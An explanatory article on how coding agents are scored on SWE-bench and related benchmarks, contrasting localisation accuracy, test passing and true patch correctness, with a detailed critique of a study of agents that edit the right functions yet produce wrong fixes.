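# Right place, wrong fix: localisation accuracy and patch correctness in the evaluation of coding agents

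## What localisation scores and test results each measure

Automated issue resolution is the task of changing software to fix a bug or add a feature described in an issue, a short text usually posted on the code-hosting site GitHub. A coding agent receives the issue and the software's repository, which holds the source files and their full change history. The agent works in a loop, searching for files that seem relevant, reading functions inside them, editing some lines, and perhaps running the program to see what happens. It then submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and returns their results. The full record of the agent's actions and observations on one task is called a trajectory.

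Researchers can score such a run automatically in two ways. They can measure localisation by comparing the places the agent changed with the places a human developer changed to fix the same issue, or they can apply the patch and run tests. Both are easier substitutes for determining whether the patch is correct. A correct patch makes the software behave as the issue and the project require on all inputs, including those the tests don't cover.

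### How SWE-bench builds and grades a task

Most research on these agents uses the SWE-bench benchmark or a descendant of it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned the history of 12 popular Python projects into 2,294 tasks. They collected about 93,000 pull requests, which are developers' proposals to merge a change into a project, and kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and edited at least one test file. A script then split each change in two. Edits to files with a word like "test" in the path became the test patch, and all other edits became the reference patch, the human fix that the literature also calls the gold or oracle patch.

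To check a candidate task, Jimenez and colleagues restored the repository to its state just before the pull request, installed it, applied the test patch and ran the tests. Then they applied the reference patch and ran the tests again. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second are the task's fail-to-pass tests, and those that passed both times are its pass-to-pass tests. They discarded candidates that had no fail-to-pass tests or would not install or run. They also discarded candidates whose first run showed errors typical of a test calling a function that does not exist yet, because an agent would be unlikely to guess the name the developer later chose.

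The agent sees little of this. As Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, explain, it gets the repository as it stood before the change and the text of the issue. The reference patch and the test patch stay hidden. Once the agent has submitted its own patch, grading goes as follows:

1. Reset the repository to its starting state and install it.
2. Apply the test patch, then the agent's patch. If the agent's patch does not apply, a script tries to mend its formatting and applies it again. A second failure scores zero.
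3. Run the test files that the test patch touches.
4. Look up every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test in the output. A missing test counts as a failure.

The task is resolved only if all of those tests pass, with no partial credit. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved. Later benchmarks have mostly kept this design. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions for Java and other languages, for issues that contain images, and for new features. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026), another survey, uses the rule about the two groups of tests as its general definition of success.

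The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so whether the agent is judged to have dealt with the issue often depends on a single test. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the procedure runs only the test files the pull request modified, not the project's whole test suite. A patch can therefore break something that another test file covers and still count as resolved.

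Many results in this field come from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen SWE-bench tasks for unclear issues and unsuitable tests. The developers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the 500 tasks, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Brand and Denain found that the reference patches for the under-15-minute tasks change five lines on average.

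An early experiment on SWE-bench showed that finding the code to change was not the only obstacle to fixing it, even though the fixes are small and the repositories large. The median task has a codebase of roughly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines, and its reference patch edits one function and about 15 lines. When Jimenez and colleagues gave the language model Claude 2 the files that the reference patch edits, its resolve rate rose from about 2% to 4.8%. It reached 5.9% when they hid everything in those files except the lines near the human edits. Claude 2 is very weak by present standards, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

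### Scoring the location

A localisation score treats the reference patch as an answer key. Let G be the set of places the reference patch changes and A the set of places the agent names or changes. Then

precision = |G ∩ A| / |A|

recall = |G ∩ A| / |G|

where the bars mean "number of elements in" and G ∩ A is the set of places in both. Precision is the share of the agent's places that belong to the reference set, and recall is the share of the reference set that the agent reached. Both are necessary. *OrcaLoca* (2025), which describes a localisation agent, adds a precision measure for exactly this reason: an output listing every function in the repository would always contain the right one and would be useless.

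The elements can be files, functions or lines. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the formulas at three points in a trajectory: to the files the agent opened, the functions it displayed, and the functions its final patch changed. Only the last concerns the patch itself. Precision at the earlier points mostly reflects how widely the agent searched, and agents in the study opened 8 to 12 times as many files as the reference patch required.

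Localisation scores fall as the unit gets smaller. *IssueExec* (2026) reports that another localisation tool has a recall of 70% for files, 58% for modules and 41% for functions when only its first-ranked answer counts. Researchers rarely report line-level scores. *A Benchmark for Localizing Code and Non-Code Issues in Software Projects* (2025) omits them on the grounds that models typically score below 1% and that a developer who knows the right function can usually work out the rest. Function-level scores cannot cover fixes that change no existing function, and *LocAgent* (2025) drops 26 of 300 tasks for that reason.

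Tools that output a ranked list are usually scored by top-k accuracy, written Acc@k. LocAgent counts a task as a success only if every place in the reference set appears among the first k answers. *SWE-Adept* (2026) uses the same rule, with k = 3 for files and k = 5 for functions. In *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!*, Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues (2018) followed an older and much looser convention, counting a bug as localised if any reported line matched any faulty place. When Jimenez and colleagues tested a keyword search against the files in the reference patches, the search found all of the right files in 40% of tasks and at least one of them in 51%. A claim that an agent "found the bug" therefore needs to state which rule was used and whether it was applied to files, functions or lines.

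To see how the scores work, suppose the reference patch changes functions f and g in one file, and the agent changes f and h in the same file.

- At file level, G and A are the same single file, so precision and recall are both 1.
- At function level, G = {f, g} and A = {f, h}. One function is in both sets, so precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/2.
- Under the strict rule the agent has failed to localise the bug at function level. Under the loose rule it has succeeded.
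- At line level, suppose the reference patch changes four lines and the agent changes three, of which one is in both sets. Recall is 1/4 and precision 1/3.

Suppose f decides whether an order gets a bulk discount, and the bug is that an order of exactly 100 units gets none. The reference patch changes `quantity > 100` to `quantity >= 100`. The agent makes the same change in f, plus its edit to h. A second agent edits the same lines of f and h but writes `quantity < 100` in f, so small orders now get the discount and large ones lose it. Every score listed above is the same for both agents' patches.

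The localisation formulas compare two sets of code locations and don't take the text of the change as input. Any two patches that edit the same locations must therefore get the same score, even if one fixes the function and the other empties it. This is true whether the formulas compare functions or lines, because a line number also only identifies a location. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own measures and report test results alongside them.

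Wang and colleagues describe a bug in SymPy, a computer algebra system. With a setting called `evaluate` switched off, SymPy failed to create an ordinary two-dimensional point because its check for imaginary numbers misfired and reported imaginary coordinates where there were none. The reference patch corrects the check so that it properly tests whether the imaginary part is zero. The agent's patch skips the check when `evaluate` is off, which removes the error but also lets SymPy accept points whose coordinates really are imaginary. Both patches change the same `if` statement, and both pass the benchmark's tests. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent failed to locate the bug properly. That is a fair description of its diagnosis, although it edited the right part of the code.

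A patch that works can also get a low location score, because the reference patch is one of several fixes that might work. Kim and colleagues found 106 runs, 8.6% of those that resolved their task, in which the patch had a function-level recall below 0.8. They read ten low-recall cases by hand. In some, the agent had changed only part of what the developer changed, which was enough to pass the tests. In others, it had fixed the bug along a different code path. One such patch, for the web framework Django, edits `contenttypes/fields.py` where the reference patch edits `fields/__init__.py`.

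Such cases look like a minority. In 93.7% of the 350 tasks that at least two models resolved, all the successful patches changed exactly the same functions. But Kim and colleagues note that these are the easier tasks, since a task that no model solves has no successful patches to compare, and a hard task may well allow a wider range of fixes. So a low localisation score on a simple bug is decent evidence that something went wrong, but it is weaker evidence on harder bugs.

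### Scoring the outcome

Researchers used to grade generated code normally by comparing it with a reference solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for running tests instead, because a huge number of different programs do the same thing and similarity to one of them is a poor guide to whether a program works. They found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures overlapping word sequences. Localisation scores also rely on comparison with one reference, but they use less information than BLEU because they record only where each change was made and ignore its text.

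Chen and colleagues also gave the standard estimator for repeated attempts. Let an agent make n attempts at a task, of which c pass the tests. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Of those choices, C(n−c, k) contain nothing but failures. So the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents, wanted a measure of reliability. A shop whose agent handles a refund properly one time in five gets little comfort from a high pass@5. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts pass:

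pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With n = 10 attempts, c = 3 passes and k = 2, there are 45 ways to pick two attempts. Both fail in 21 of these pairs, one passes and one fails in another 21, and both pass in 3. pass@2 is therefore 24/45, or 53%, and pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%. The pass rate for a single attempt is 3/10, or 30%.

The counting formulas give unbiased estimates of pass@k and pass^k. Putting the pass rate of 0.3 into the textbook formulas instead gives 1 − 0.7² = 51% for pass@2 and 0.3² = 9% for pass^2. This in effect allows the same attempt to be drawn twice, so on average it underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k.

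A second trap is averaging across tasks too early. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k and pass^k must be estimated for each task before they are averaged. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, one that the agent always passes and one that it never passes. Both pass@2 and pass^2 are 50%. Pooling the attempts first would give an overall pass rate of 50%, and applying the formulas to that rate would give 75% for pass@2 and 25% for pass^2. The gap would wrongly suggest that the agent's success on a given task varies by chance.

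When k = 1, pass@k and pass^k are the same. Headline scores on coding benchmarks usually report this figure, pass@1, which is the share of tasks resolved at the first attempt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most papers use only one run per task. They ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. That difference is as large as many reported improvements. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

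In all of these formulas, c is the number of attempts that passed the tests, including any with wrong patches.

### Plausible and correct patches before language models

Researchers knew that a patch could pass its tests without being correct well before coding agents existed. In the 2010s, researchers in automated program repair studied tools that searched through small edits to faulty code and kept an edit if the test suite passed. They came to call such an edit a "plausible" patch and reserved "correct" for patches that fix the defect.

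In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the published patches of three systems, the best known of which was GenProg. Earlier work had credited GenProg with fixing 55 of 105 defects, but they found that it had a correct patch for only 2. For 37 of the 55, none of the patches produced the right output on the test inputs. Some of the test scripts had checked only that the program ended without reporting an error.

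Most of the plausible patches were equivalent to removing functionality, for instance by cutting a block of code or returning early from a function. This was true of 104 of GenProg's 110. Qi and colleagues then built a system, Kali, that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, which was at least as good as the systems it imitated. When they reran GenProg with better tests on the cases it had failed, GenProg produced no patches.

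According to "An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems", Kali's patches could still help developers find defects because they often identified the exact lines that needed changing. A patch that removes the faulty feature can be in exactly the right place but worthless as a repair.

Location had a research tradition of its own, called fault localisation. The repair systems that Liu and colleagues reviewed mostly relied on a method that runs the test suite and gives each statement s a suspicion score. The usual formula was Ochiai's:

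suspicion(s) = failed(s) / √( (failed(s) + passed(s)) × (failed(s) + failed(¬s)) )

Here failed(s) and passed(s) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute s, and failed(¬s) is the number of failing tests that don't. A statement scores 1 if every failing test runs it and no passing test does. The repair system then tried edits at the most suspicious places first. Unlike an agent on SWE-bench, it had the failing test to work from.

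Liu and colleagues were concerned that comparisons of repair systems were unfair. Papers ranked the systems by how many bugs they fixed in Defects4J, a collection of 395 Java bugs, but the systems had not all located the bugs in the same way. The experiments with HDRepair, for example, assumed that the faulty method was already known. The rankings therefore mixed skill at finding bugs with skill at fixing them, and nobody could tell how much each contributed to a system's lead.

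Their table of published results also lists plausible and correct patches separately. SimFix had plausible patches for 56 bugs and correct ones for 34. CapGen had 25 and 21, and jKali, a Java version of Kali, had 22 and 1. Ranked by plausible patches, jKali is nearly level with CapGen. People judged correctness by comparing each patch with the developer's own, which takes time and again relies on the reference patch.

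### Three separate facts about a patch

A patch may or may not match the reference location, pass the tests, or be correct. None of these three properties determines another, and all eight combinations can occur. In the table, a patch matches the reference location if it edits every function that the reference patch edits.

| Location matches | Passes the tests | Correct | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
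| Yes | Yes | Yes | An ordinary success |
| Yes | Yes | No | A false pass in the right place, like the SymPy patch that switched off the check |
| Yes | No | Yes | A false rejection: a good fix in the expected functions fails a test that demands some detail the issue never mentioned |
| Yes | No | No | Right place, wrong fix: the agent edited the right functions and got the logic wrong |
| No | Yes | Yes | A valid fix in a different place from the reference |
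| No | Yes | No | A false pass elsewhere, for instance a patch that hides the symptom further down the line |
| No | No | Yes | A valid fix in a different place that the tests also reject, so that both measures count a good patch as a failure |
| No | No | No | An ordinary miss |

A program can fill in the first two columns, which sort patches into four groups. Each group has one row for correct patches and one for incorrect patches. Even a patch that matches the reference location and passes every test may be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that false passes on SWE-bench Verified inflated the resolve rates of the agents they studied by about six percentage points.

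The two measures also fail for different reasons, so combining them does not fix either. Tests miss a wrong patch when no test input triggers the faulty behaviour, while a location score misses one whenever the edit is in the right function, even if many inputs would expose the fault. To fill in the third column, someone has to write new tests that distinguish the patch from the reference, or read the code.

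## Agent runs that edited the right functions and still failed

Kim and colleagues collected 16,758 trajectories to find out how often agents edit the right functions and still get the fix wrong. The trajectories come from seven models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five versions of Qwen3. The models ran in three scaffolds. SWE-agent gives the model special commands for viewing and editing files, OpenHands has its own tools for the same jobs, and LiveSWEAgent offers only a command line. Of the runs, 9,500 are on SWE-bench Verified and 7,258 are on PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

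### Sorting failed runs by stage

Kim and colleagues compute recall at three points in each run: search recall for the files the agent opened, read recall for the functions it displayed, and edit recall for the functions it edited. A failed run then goes into the first of these buckets whose condition it meets:

1. Search: search recall is below 0.5.
2. Read: the agent opened enough files, but read recall is below 0.5.
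3. Edit target: the agent displayed enough functions, but edit recall is below 0.5.
4. Edit quality: edit recall is at least 0.5, and the tests still fail.

If the reference patch changes two functions in one file, an agent that displays both but edits only one has a recall of 1 for files opened, 1 for functions displayed and 0.5 for functions edited. Its failure then counts as one of edit quality. The average reference patch in SWE-bench Verified changes 2.1 functions, so an agent said to have edited "the right functions" will often have edited only half of them.

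The table gives the percentage of each model's failures in each bucket when the scaffold is SWE-agent.

| Model | SWE-bench: search | Read | Edit target | Edit quality | PolyBench: search | Read | Edit target | Edit quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 20.9 | 68.1 | 18.8 | 41.3 | 8.7 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.6 | 8.0 | 14.2 | 69.1 | 27.8 | 30.1 | 8.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 9.1 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 66.8 | 28.0 | 39.8 | 11.1 | 21.1 |
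| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 11.7 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 66.7 | 26.8 | 36.6 | 11.5 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.7 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 64.7 | 38.3 | 25.8 | 11.2 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.7 | 9.4 | 27.3 | 37.6 | 61.4 | 15.3 | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1 | 11.1 | 2.4 | 45.5 | 99.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| All failures | 19.3 | 9.0 | 14.8 | 56.9 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 8.7 | 19.3 |

Edit quality accounts for 65–69% of the five stronger models' failures on SWE-bench Verified and 61–68% in OpenHands. Kim and colleagues combine these ranges into their headline figure of 60–69%. In LiveSWEAgent, edit quality also accounts for most failures by GPT-5 (68%), GPT-5-mini (63%) and Qwen3-235B (58%). For the two Qwen3-Coder models, it accounts for only 40% and 33%, and another category is very slightly larger.

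The SWE-bench half of the table covers 1,607 failed runs, while the resolve rates that Kim and colleagues report imply about 1,930. Over half of the missing runs are from Qwen3-8B, so the gap hardly affects the figures for the stronger models.

On PolyBench, search and read failures together make up 60% of GPT-5's failures, compared with 11% on SWE-bench Verified. PolyBench's reference patches are only slightly larger (2.4 functions on average instead of 2.1), so bigger fixes are not an obvious explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest that repositories in several languages are harder to navigate. That may be right, but PolyBench also has different projects and kinds of issue, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of language. Read recall also depends on a parser that recognises functions in each language, and Kim and colleagues say that its fallback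 can miss complex constructs, which would look like a failure to read the code.

The finding that strong agents mostly fail after reaching the right code holds for SWE-bench Verified but not for PolyBench, where even GPT-5's failures usually came before it reached that code.

### Kinds of edit-quality failure

Kim and colleagues then looked at what went wrong in the 914 edit-quality failures that SWE-agent produced on SWE-bench Verified. A program labelled each run using three signals:

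- the share of the lines deleted by the reference patch that also appear in the agent's edits
- the share of the words and symbols added by the reference patch that the agent's edits also contain
- the number of replacement commands the agent issued on the reference patch's files.

The program applied a fixed list of rules in order. For example, if both overlaps exceeded 0.5 at some point in the run, it labelled the run a near-correct fix that the agent later spoiled. If the overlaps were low and the agent had made at least three attempts, it labelled the run thrashing.

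| Label | Share of the 914 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 33.0% | The edit is in the right place but does the wrong thing |
| Thrashing | 29.1% | Repeated edits to the right file, none of them close to the reference |
| Wrong function in file | 17.6% | Right file, wrong function |
| Near-correct, later corrupted | 10.6% | An edit resembles the reference, and a later edit spoils it |
| Incomplete scope | 7.9% | The fix covers only part of what the reference changes |
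| No edit to the file | 1.8% | The agent read the right file but did not edit it |

Kim and colleagues group thrashing and corrupted fixes together as "coherence collapse", which gives their paper its title and is the largest category at 39.7%. Its rank depends on the grouping, since wrong logic is more common than either thrashing or corrupted fixes alone. It also depends on the model. Wrong logic accounts for 38 of GPT-5's failures and coherence collapse for 37, while for Qwen3-32B the counts are 37 and 66.

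The two parts of coherence collapse, thrashing and corrupted fixes, relate differently to run length. Thrashing accounts for 10.5% of edit-quality failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest, whereas corrupted fixes stay at about 10–11% throughout. Thrashing is partly tied to run length by definition, because making three or more attempts takes time. But the steady share of corrupted fixes is decent evidence that agents don't corrupt fixes simply because the run has become too long for the model to keep track of.

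The label "near-correct" is generous for many of the 97 runs that received it. When Kim and colleagues compared the best intermediate edit from each run with the reference patch in detail, 5 were identical apart from whitespace, 25 were close, 66 matched only in part and 1 was different. For about 30 runs, then, there is strong evidence that the agent had the fix and lost it.

### Fixes that the agents made and then lost

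In matplotlib-20859, a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, users could not add a legend to a SubFigure, a figure nested inside another. The code in `legend.py` checked whether the legend's parent was a `Figure`, and a SubFigure is not one. Both types belong to a broader class called `FigureBase`. The reference patch imports `FigureBase` instead of `Figure` and makes the same substitution in the check. GPT-5 went about it as follows:

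1. At turn 48 it changed the import line exactly as the reference patch does.
2. At turn 70 it changed the check to `FigureBase`, also as in the reference, but in the same edit it made the code use `parent.figure` where the reference uses `parent`.
3. It submitted both edits, and the extra `.figure` made the tests fail.

Kim and colleagues classify this as a correct edit that a later edit broke, and say that the import change alone would have been enough. That seems wrong, because the import change was only half of the fix. After turn 48 the check still referred to `Figure`, a name the file no longer imported, so the agent had to make a second edit, which it got wrong.

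The second case is clearer. In django-15277, Django's `CharField` added a maximum-length validator even to fields with no maximum length. The reference patch puts the line that adds the validator under the condition `if self.max_length is not None`. Here the model was Qwen3-32B:

1. At turn 34 it made an edit identical to the reference patch.
2. Fourteen turns later it attempted the same fix again. This time it replaced a larger block of text and accidentally deleted a neighbouring line that sets `db_collation`, which broke the initialisation of the field.
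3. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the error, and no change to Django.

Kim and colleagues extracted the turn-34 edit, along with the edits identical to the reference from the four other runs that had one, and ran them through the SWE-bench grader. All five passed. They conclude that saving a checkpoint whenever an edit passes the tests, and blocking later changes, would have made these runs pass.

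The informative finding is that the agents had written the reference patch at all. The five passes are not very surprising, because SWE-bench only includes tasks whose reference patch passes the tests. Five runs are only 0.3% of the 1,607 failures, and the 30 close or identical edits would be 1.9%. Kim and colleagues present the result as proof that such cases exist, and treat 30 as the maximum.

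Using checkpoints in practice would be harder. The simplest version that Kim and colleagues describe runs the fail-to-pass tests after every edit, but SWE-bench hides those tests from the agent. A developer's existing test suite normally passes before the bug is fixed, so passing it again doesn't show that the fix works. The agent would need a good test of its own. Kim and colleagues also estimate that testing after every edit would multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40.

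### Telling the agent that it has found the right file

Kim and colleagues also tested whether agents fail because they don't trust what they have found. They reran GPT-5 in SWE-agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Whenever the agent opened a file that the reference patch changes, it received a message that the file was relevant. This happened in 490 tasks, and the resolve rate rose from 66.0% to 70.6% (p < 0.001). The message only confirms that a file the agent has already opened is relevant, so it is weaker help than telling the model the location in advance.

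A gain of 4.6 points is about 23 tasks, and the agent had failed 170. Confirmation helps, but most of the failures remain. This fits the view that choosing the file is a minor obstacle for GPT-5 on this benchmark.

The message relies on the reference patch, which nobody has when fixing a new bug, so Kim and colleagues tried a substitute. They listed the files that at least three of the six other models had opened on the same task, and sent GPT-5 the confirmation when it opened one of them. The list included at least one correct file in 477 of the 490 tasks, but only 52.4% of the listed files were in the reference patch.

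With this consensus signal, the resolve rate was 69.0%, a gain of 3.0 points (p = 0.08). GPT-5 resolved 39 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 24 that it had previously resolved. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to false confirmations that led the agent to edit the wrong place. With 500 tasks, the experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true effect of 3 points, so it is weak evidence either way. Bjarnason and colleagues also measured variation between identical runs, which is another reason not to rely on a single comparison. The method is also expensive because several other models have to attempt each task first.

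### How many of these runs edited the right functions?

Kim and colleagues say that 60–69% of the stronger models' failures "reach and edit the correct functions yet still produce incorrect patches", but their labels conflict with this. A run should enter the edit-quality bucket only if the agent edited at least half of the reference functions, yet 17.6% of the runs in it are labelled as having edited the wrong function and 1.8% as not having edited the file.

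The final patch in django-15277 changes no part of Django. A third example, django-11848, concerns how Django reads two-digit years in HTTP dates. GPT-5 made two edits to the right file, but neither contained the needed logic. Its next two edits failed because the text they were meant to replace was no longer there. It then stopped editing that file and submitted a change to `django/db/migrations/serializer.py`, which is unrelated to HTTP dates.

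Such runs end up in the edit-quality bucket because of how Kim and colleagues compute edit recall. They present it as a score for the final patch, but the algorithm in their appendix adds the target of every edit command in the run to a set. It never removes a target, even if the agent undoes the edit. Edit recall therefore measures whether the agent tried to edit the right function at any point. In django-11848, the edits at turns 22 and 28 could earn full credit whatever the agent later submitted.

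The runs labelled "wrong function in file" are harder to explain, because either the label or the credit for editing the right function could be mistaken. According to the appendix, the reference functions come from the headers in a patch file, each of which gives the nearest function or class heading above a block of changes. That heading may belong to the enclosing class or a neighbouring function, so an agent could get credit for editing the wrong function. The label could also be wrong, because the labelling program never compares function names. It assigns "wrong function in file" by default to runs that meet none of its other conditions, which could well include a fix to the right function that looks very different from the reference.

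If the labels are right, the headline figure is too high. GPT-5 had 163 failures in the table, and 111 of them (68%) were in the edit-quality bucket. Of those 111, 23 have the wrong-function label and 1 has the no-edit label. Removing them leaves 87, or 53% of all failures. The same subtraction gives 53–56% for all five stronger models in SWE-agent. Kim and colleagues did not label the OpenHands failures, but a similar reduction of about a fifth would lower the OpenHands range from 61–68% to roughly 49–55%.

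This still counts runs like django-11848, in which the agent edited the right function and then abandoned it. It is unclear how many of the thrashing runs ended that way. Leaving out every case of coherence collapse would reduce GPT-5's figure to 31%, which is surely too low, because in runs like matplotlib-20859 the final patch edits the right code. In a little over half of the stronger models' failures on SWE-bench Verified, the agent probably edited the right functions at some point, and in a smaller, unknown share, the final patch included such an edit.

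The choice of threshold matters less. GPT-5's edit-quality share is 69.9% if the threshold is lowered from 0.5 to 0.3, and 55.8% if it is raised to 0.7. Edit quality remains the largest bucket for all five stronger models at each setting, with shares between 53% and 72%. Kim and colleagues also varied the thresholds in the labelling program, and the share of coherence collapse ranged from 36% to 56%.

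To check the labels, a second author read 100 of the edit-quality failures without seeing the program's output. With the labels merged into three classes, the reader's matched the program's in 90% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80. But merging puts wrong logic and wrong function in the same class, so these figures can't support the distinction between them, which matters most here. With all six categories, agreement was 77% and kappa 0.68. In all ten three-class disagreements, the reader labelled the failure coherence collapse and the program assigned a different label, so the program may be undercounting coherence collapse.

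All of these scores also depend on treating one human patch as the answer. Kim and colleagues tried a wider reference set that adds the callers and callees of the changed functions, along with the files containing them. This set had 11.7 times as many files. Mean search recall fell from 0.76 to 0.29 and nearly all failures were reclassified as search failures, but the models' ranking did not change. They prefer the narrow set because an agent doesn't need to open every related file, which seems right. Still, the share of failures in each bucket depends partly on the reference set, so comparing models is safer than quoting any one percentage. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) looks for signs of trouble in a trajectory without using a reference patch.

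### What other failure studies found

Other researchers have sorted failed runs by different methods, and most agree that strong models fail more often at writing the fix than at finding the file. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify unresolved runs on SWE-bench Verified by the stage that failed first. They gave it the agent's final patch and the end of the run, so the result does not depend on counting every edit along the way.

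For the smallest model in that study, Nemotron-3 30B, 56% of failures began with choosing the wrong file and 32% with writing the patch. The shares were 16% and 65% for Nemotron-3 550B, and 16% and 60% for Mistral Medium 3.5. The remaining failures began with choosing the wrong lines in the right file or at the verification stage. Three people checked 50 of the judge's diagnoses between them, and their agreement with the judge ranged from 87.5% to 100%.

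The tools also made a large difference. When Fan and colleagues took away Mistral's tools for searching, reading and editing files and left it with only a command line, its unresolved runs rose from 157 to 273. The share of those runs in which it failed to find the right file rose from 16% (about 25 runs) to 41% (113 runs). A model that finds the code easily in one scaffold may therefore struggle to find it in another.

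In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 three times each on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and diagnosed the 243 failed runs by hand. They attributed 37% to the strategy or logic of the fix, 29% to misunderstanding the problem and only 7% to localisation. They also judged 16.5% of the failed patches to be correct and wrongly rejected by the tests. Kim and colleagues count every patch that fails the tests as a failure, so their edit-quality bucket probably contains some correct patches too.

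In one of these cases, Gemini edited the same few lines of the scikit-learn library as the reference patch but got the fix wrong. The library needed an extra threshold at the start of a ROC curve, a plot used to evaluate classifiers, so that the curve would always begin at the origin. The person who reported the issue suggested keeping the threshold at or below 1. Gemini followed the suggestion and wrote a rule to cap the value, whereas the reference patch sets it to infinity. Jiang and colleagues attribute 27 of the 243 failures to misleading hints like this, nine for each model.

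Another case resembles the lost fixes that Kim and colleagues found. GPT-5 correctly worked out that sorting a list of cluster centres would fix a different scikit-learn bug. It tried to make the change with a text-replacement command that matched nothing in the file and reported no error. When the tests kept failing, GPT-5 concluded that its idea had been wrong and replaced it with a worse one.

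The 7% for localisation depends partly on Jiang and colleagues' definition, which counts a run as a localisation failure if the agent never inspected or changed one of the places that needed editing. In one such run on Django, the agent added a new parameter to the main constraint classes but missed a related class in the PostgreSQL code. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, a run like this could be an edit-quality failure, since the agent may have edited more than half of the right functions. In another case, Claude made the astropy library write tables with extra header rows but did not update the code that reads them back. Jiang and colleagues call this a partial fix, although one could equally say that the agent missed the second location.

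In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found 55 tasks that no agent had solved. Twelve of these have a reference patch that changes at most 10 lines in a single file. The best agent on each task found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute 10 of the 12 failures to poor judgement about which part of the program should change. In another, the agent abandoned a correct fix.

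Finding the right file is a loose standard for localisation, as the study's main example shows. Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on some high-density screens, and a bug doubled it again each time the figure was saved and reloaded. The reference patch restores the original value in `figure.py` before saving. The agent found `figure.py` and understood the doubling, but edited four other files to try to prevent it. A function-level score would count this as a localisation failure. Agents may also have failed some of the 12 tasks because the tests check for something that the issue doesn't mention. That could explain why all 19 agents failed tasks that look easy, and these tasks had more fail-to-pass tests on average than comparable tasks that every agent solved (2.4 against 1.2).

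Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that each of the 19 agents took more steps on average in its failed runs than in its successful ones. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, at 44.0 steps against 39.6. Hard tasks lead to both long runs and failures, so length alone is weak evidence that an agent is thrashing.

Some studies attribute a much higher share of failures to bad patches, but their categories give little indication of whether the patch edited the right code. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) classifies 115 of 126 unresolved tasks (91%) as wrong fixes, which means only that the patch applied and the fail-to-pass tests still failed. *SWE-Next* (2026) attributes 75.7% of failures to patch quality and 8.7% to search or localisation, but "patch quality" means that a target test failed, which would normally include patches to the wrong function.

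*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) does compare locations, and it finds that failed patches often edit the right file. About 60% of failed patches on SWE-bench Verified edited a file from the reference patch, and on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset of SWE-bench, the share was as high as 81%. The function-level results are harder to reconcile with those of Kim and colleagues. The best of the three agents on Lite matched the reference at function level in only 33.5% of its successful patches, whereas Kim and colleagues found a recall of at least 0.8 in more than 91% of successful runs. Differences between the benchmarks and agents seem unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the two studies probably match functions in different ways. Until the gap is explained, file-level results look more trustworthy than function-level ones.

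Newer versions have since replaced the GPT-5 and Qwen3 models that Kim and colleagues tested, so the exact percentages may no longer hold. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on later models. The researchers studied two DeepSeek and two Qwen models released between December 2025 and September 2026. They used SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose fixes often run to hundreds of lines. These models write out their reasoning before each action, so the researchers could check the claims it contained about the code.

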